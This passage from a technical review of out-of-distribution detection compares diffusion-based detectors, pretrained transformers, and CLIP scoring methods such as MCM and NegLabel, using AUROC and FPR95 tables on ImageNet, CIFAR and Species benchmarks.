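| EigenScore | 83.8% | 73.2% | 71.6% |
| DiffPath | 78.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| DUO | 89.7% | 88.2% | 99.9% |

LMD and EigenScore decline from column to column, while DiffPath and DUO do best on the largest images. The known images, the unknown images and the diffusion model all change along with the size, so neither trend isolates the effect of the number of pixels. As with classifiers, isolating it would require training the same kind of model on the same photographs at several sizes.

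Differences between implementations are another reason for caution. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the reconstruction method DDPM-OOD has an AUROC of 39.0% in Heng and colleagues' comparison and 94.4% in *DUO*. Since the same method can differ by 55 points on the same pair of datasets, a ten-point decline between two image sizes is weak evidence of an effect of image size.

The 32×32 results allow a cleaner comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known images. Both have 50,000 training photographs of the same size, and the detectors use no labels, but CIFAR-100 shows a wider range of objects. Of the ten diffusion-based detectors in *DUO*, nine did worse with CIFAR-100 on both SVHN and CelebA. DUO's own AUROC fell from 98.6% to 83.9% on SVHN and from 87.2% to 54.4% on CelebA. Results were less consistent for three older methods based on Glow, two of which improved slightly. The diffusion-based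 detectors use no logits or class averages, so their decline suggests that more varied known images can make detection harder even without a classifier.

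## Whether large pretrained models remove the problem

In 2021, pretraining on a very large collection of photographs seemed to have almost solved one of the standard near-OOD tests. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a vision transformer pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and applied the Mahalanobis score to its features, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown images. AUROC rose from about 85%, the previous best, to 96%. The researchers also tried an easier version of the task by eye and reached an AUROC of about 96%.

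### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

In the 2022 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues objected that more than 1,000 classes of ImageNet-21K overlap with CIFAR-10. For example, CIFAR-100 has no class for dogs, but the transformer had learned to recognise dogs before it was trained on any CIFAR-100 images. Its success might depend on having already been trained on the supposedly unknown objects.

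Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining had an AUROC of only 81.71%. Fort and colleagues also compared two transformers with about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. The one pretrained without labels had an AUROC of 88.78%, and the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels had 93.05%. Learning the names of the overlapping classes may therefore account for a few points of the difference, though the transformer pretrained without labels could still have learned what dogs look like.

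Their experiment with bacterial DNA avoids the overlap. They pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters of DNA sequences, then trained it to classify ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The unknown test sequences came from 60 classes discovered after 2016, which were not in the pretraining data. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 77.49%, compared with 64.75% for a convolutional network without pretraining. The two networks also differed in design, so pretraining may not account for all of the improvement.

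### Species

To test image classifiers without the overlap, Hendrycks and colleagues collected Species, a dataset of photographs of more than a thousand species that have no class in ImageNet-21K. They tested three network designs, all trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 11,000 remaining classes served as the known classes. The table gives AUROC for two of the designs.

| Unknown images | ResNet, MSP | ResNet, MaxLogit | Transformer, MSP | Transformer, MaxLogit |
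|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amphibians | 40.1% | 48.3% | 41.3% | 49.0% |
| Fish | 40.6% | 55.5% | 41.2% | 53.6% |
| Mammals | 45.0% | 50.0% | 47.6% | 47.5% |
| Plants | 68.4% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Fungi | 66.0% | 76.8% | 63.9% | 76.1% |
| Microorganisms | 76.3% | 82.4% | 69.3% | 81.0% |
| Average of all ten groups | 54.6% | 63.2% | 53.7% | 61.9% |

The transformer was no better than the ResNet, and MSP was barely better than chance. MaxLogit, which does not penalise a familiar image for fitting several similar classes, scored about eight points higher on average.

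Species is a hard test because many of its unknowns closely resemble known classes. ImageNet-21K covers many animals, and an unknown frog looks much like the known frogs. Both networks did far better on microorganisms with the same known classes, so the number of classes alone can't explain the low average.

Some of the images treated as unknown may contain known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet-1K class in 57% of the Species images they inspected, and ImageNet-21K covers nearly all of those classes. If a detector scored these images like ordinary known ones, the transformer's 61.9% with MaxLogit would correspond to about 78% on the remaining images. This rough estimate suggests that the published average understates the detector's performance.

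The experiment doesn't directly refute Fort and colleagues either. Hendrycks and colleagues used the pretrained classifiers as they were, with thousands of known classes, and did not try the Mahalanobis score. They also didn't test a network without the pretraining, so the Species results can't show whether pretraining helped. The results do show that a transformer with ImageNet-21K pretraining can still fail badly. To settle the dispute, researchers could repeat the pretraining without the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10.

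*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) extended the method of Fort and colleagues to ImageNet-1K, with iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures as the unknown images. The method's average FPR95 was 45.12% with a ViT-B transformer and 43.65% with the larger ViT-L, both higher than the 39.97% that Huang and Li's MOS had reached on the same test with a ResNet. The method had been almost perfect with 100 known classes, but with 1,000 it accepted nearly half of the unknown images, even though most of these were scenes, plants and textures rather than close relatives of the known classes.

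### Comparing an image with the names of the known classes

CLIP can detect unknown images without any training on the known classes. It has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training on 400 million pairs of images and captions brought the vectors of matching pairs close together. Each class name goes into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a goldfish".

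Let $s_i(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class $i$. The score of Ming and colleagues, maximum concept matching (MCM), is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is usually 1. CLIP's similarities are typically about 0.3 for a matching phrase and 0.1 for others. With 100 classes, a clear match therefore scores only about 0.012, and an image equally similar to every class scores 0.010. The difference looks tiny, but detection depends only on how the scores rank the images.

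They tested MCM on subsets of ImageNet-1K and on the full set, with the same sources of unknown images throughout. The table gives FPR95.

| Known classes | iNaturalist | SUN | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.29% | 0.88% | 0.04% | 0.33% |
| 20 | 1.02% | 2.55% | 4.40% | 2.43% | 2.60% |
| 100 | 18.13% | 36.45% | 34.52% | 41.22% | 32.58% |
| 1,000 | 30.91% | 37.59% | 44.69% | 57.77% | 42.74% |

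MCM got worse at every step. The average rose by 30 points between 20 and 100 classes but by only 10 between 100 and 1,000, and the last step made almost no difference on SUN. The average was 7.09% with the 200 bird species of CUB-200 as the known classes and 0.08% with the car models of Stanford Cars. As in the *CLIPScope* results, the variety of the known classes matters as well as their number.

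*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for MCM with the same model and the same two image collections, swapping which collection is known. The FPR95 was 2.50% with ten ImageNet classes known and another hundred unknown, and 60.00% with the hundred known and the ten unknown. Ten varied classes leave most of the hundred without a close match, while a hundred classes probably include a relative of nearly every one of the ten.

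### Giving names to the unknown

Fort and colleagues had already found that naming the unknown classes can remove such an asymmetry. They compared each image with the names of the known and unknown classes, and scored it by the total probability of the known names. The table gives CLIP's AUROC.

| Known images | Unknown images | Known names only | Both sets of names |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
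| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |

The last two figures are equal because the probabilities of the two lists add up to one, so swapping the known and unknown classes reverses the ranking of the images. Once both lists are present, it makes no difference which is longer. The trouble with 100 known classes therefore came from using only the known names, since CLIP could distinguish images of those classes from CIFAR-10 images when given both lists.

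Adding a single word that describes the unknown images can improve detection. With CIFAR-100 as the known images and SVHN house numbers as the unknown ones, adding "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%. In practice, however, we rarely know in advance what a detector will encounter.

Jiang and colleagues take the missing names from a dictionary. Their method, NegLabel, works as follows:

1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large database of English words.
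2. Compare each word's text vector with those of the known class names, and keep the 10,000 words that are farthest away. The measure of distance allows for a few odd class names, so one accidental resemblance does not exclude a word.
3. Compare the image with all the known names and all the added words, and compute the share of the total that belongs to the known names:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde s_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

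Here $\tilde s_j(x)$ is the image's similarity to added word $j$, $M$ is the number of added words and $\tau$ is 0.01. In practice, the method divides the added words into 100 groups and averages the scores computed with each group, which limits the error caused by an added word that happens to match a familiar image.

Suppose the classifier for plants and sea animals receives its picture of a truck. The picture's similarity is 0.20 to the closest fish and 0.30 to the added word "lorry". If no other word comes close, the score is $e^{20}/(e^{20}+e^{30})$, or about 0.00005, and the detector rejects the picture. Without the added words, the picture would only be a poor match for every known name.

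On ImageNet-1K, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.40%, compared with 43.93% for MCM. NegLabel's classifier had 11,000 outputs instead of 1,000, so a larger output dimension does not in itself harm detection.

The score also adds up the matches to all the known names, so a husky's score does not drop if the image also matches "malamute". But this explains little of the gain. Without the groups, FPR95 was 28.19% with the sum and 27.48% with only the best-matching known name in the numerator.

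### Why more labels can help

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model in which every added word has the same small chance of matching an image, and that chance is higher for unknown images. Suppose the chance is 1% for familiar images and 2% for unknown ones. With 100 words, a familiar image matches one word on average and an unknown image two, and random variation easily hides the difference. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only 10 and 14.

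With a long list of known classes, chance matches make unknown images look familiar. Matches with added words instead count against them.

The model also assumes that the words match independently, and a dictionary has a limited number of useful words to add. The table gives the average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K for different numbers of added words.

| Added words | Words farthest from the known classes | Random words |
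|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 46.20% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

Using only the 100 most distant words does not help, probably because they are as far from the unknown images as from the known ones. A list of 50,000 words includes many that are close to the known classes, so known images match them too. Performance is best between these two sizes, and random words never do as well.

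The added words must also cover the kinds of things that turn up. Jiang and colleagues tried 10,000 titles of Wikipedia articles instead of WordNet words, and Peng and colleagues tried a list of common English words. These are the FPR95 figures for NegLabel with each source:

| Source of added words | iNaturalist | SUN | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (MCM) | 32.20% | 38.80% | 46.20% | 58.50% | 43.93% |
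| WordNet | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| Wikipedia titles | 20.89% | 36.05% | 47.48% | 86.68% | 47.78% |
| Common words | 65.43% | 24.22% | 34.83% | 67.75% | 48.06% |

With a list of common words instead of WordNet, NegLabel did about as well on the two sets of scenes, but it accepted 65% of the iNaturalist plants as in-distribution, twice as many as MCM, which uses no such list. Common words include names for kitchens and beaches but for few wild plants, so much of NegLabel's near-perfect result on iNaturalist seems to come from WordNet's botanical vocabulary.

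NegLabel also performs worse as known classes are added. With the same four sources of unknown images, its average FPR95 was 0.24% for 10 known classes, 2.22% for 20, 12.84% for 100 and 25.40% for 1,000. Its performance still declined less than MCM's.

### Results from 2026

Recent work mostly tries to choose better words or to learn from the images that arrive. Peng and colleagues point out that some of the added words inevitably describe known classes. They assume that the dictionary is a mixture of these words and words that fit no known class, estimate how much the first group contributes to the score, and subtract that contribution. To imitate the first group, they make slightly altered copies of the text vectors for the known class names. Average FPR95 fell from 25.40% to 22.37%.

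Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, argue that choosing words by their distance from other words is inconsistent with detection, which compares words with images. Their method chooses words by their distance from images and turns confidently rejected test images into additional text vectors. Compared with existing methods, it lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 3.47% and raised near-OOD AUROC by 5.50%.

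Two other methods keep adapting during use. In *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed word lists cover the space outside the known classes too sparsely. Their detector looks for new words as test images arrive and updates a matching set of image examples. They report an FPR95 reduction of 45.98% on ImageNet-1K, which must be relative, since NegLabel's FPR95 was only 25.40% to begin with.

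*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* goes further and replaces the text vectors. It proves that the best vector for each class is a combination of image vectors, whereas text vectors generally have components that no such combination can reproduce. Its detector starts with the text vectors and uses NegLabel to sort incoming images. It then adjusts the vectors of the known classes using confidently accepted images and those of the added labels using confidently rejected ones, and makes no adjustment for the rest. Its average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K was 12.79%, half of NegLabel's. However, the detector needs a stream of test images to learn from and might gain less where unknown images are rare.

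These far-OOD results are much better than those of 2021, but they are harder to interpret because many test images contain a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found one in 59.5% of the Places images. A detector that accepted 95% of those images would have an FPR95 of at least 56% on Places365, even if it rejected every image without a known class. Peng and colleagues' detector had an FPR95 of 32.13%, so it must reject many images that contain a known object, perhaps because the whole scene matches an added word better.

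Near-OOD detection with 1,000 classes remains much harder, and even LogitGap reached an average AUROC of only 79.2% with CLIP. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports consistent gains on near-OOD images from questioning a multimodal language model over several rounds of conversation, but with only 10 or 20 known classes. Its ImageNet-1K experiment uses far-OOD images.

Added words are least reliable when the unknown object is very similar to a known one. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a classifier that knows baskets and receives a bucket. The paper uses a toy example to show that the vector for an added word can fall among those of the known classes and so also match familiar images. Its detector compares the parts of an object, such as its body and handle, with a list of parts for each known class. It also checks how the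 parts are arranged, because a cup has a body and a handle, as a basket does, but in a different arrangement. On a fine-grained test with CUB bird species, this method reduced the false positive rate by about 55%.

### What is unknown to a model trained on the web

Ming and colleagues count an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the task's listed classes, even if CLIP saw thousands like it during pretraining. This definition suits someone who wants a plant classifier to reject images of trucks. But it also means that CLIP's success on a benchmark does not show that it would detect something absent from its training data.

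The objection about overlap that Hendrycks and colleagues raised against ImageNet-21K therefore applies even more strongly to CLIP. NegLabel depends on this overlap, because it rejects the truck by matching it with "lorry", a word CLIP learned from captioned pictures. To test CLIP on new objects, researchers would have to establish that none of the 400 million image-caption pairs it was trained on shows them.

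Hendrycks and colleagues note that iNaturalist has no photographs of more than half of all known species, so even a model trained on the whole site would encounter unfamiliar ones. NegLabel can reject a new object that has no name of its own. An undescribed beetle, for example, might match the added word "weevil" better than it matches any known class. But if the known classes include several beetles, the closest match is likely to be one of those, and the detector will accept the new beetle.
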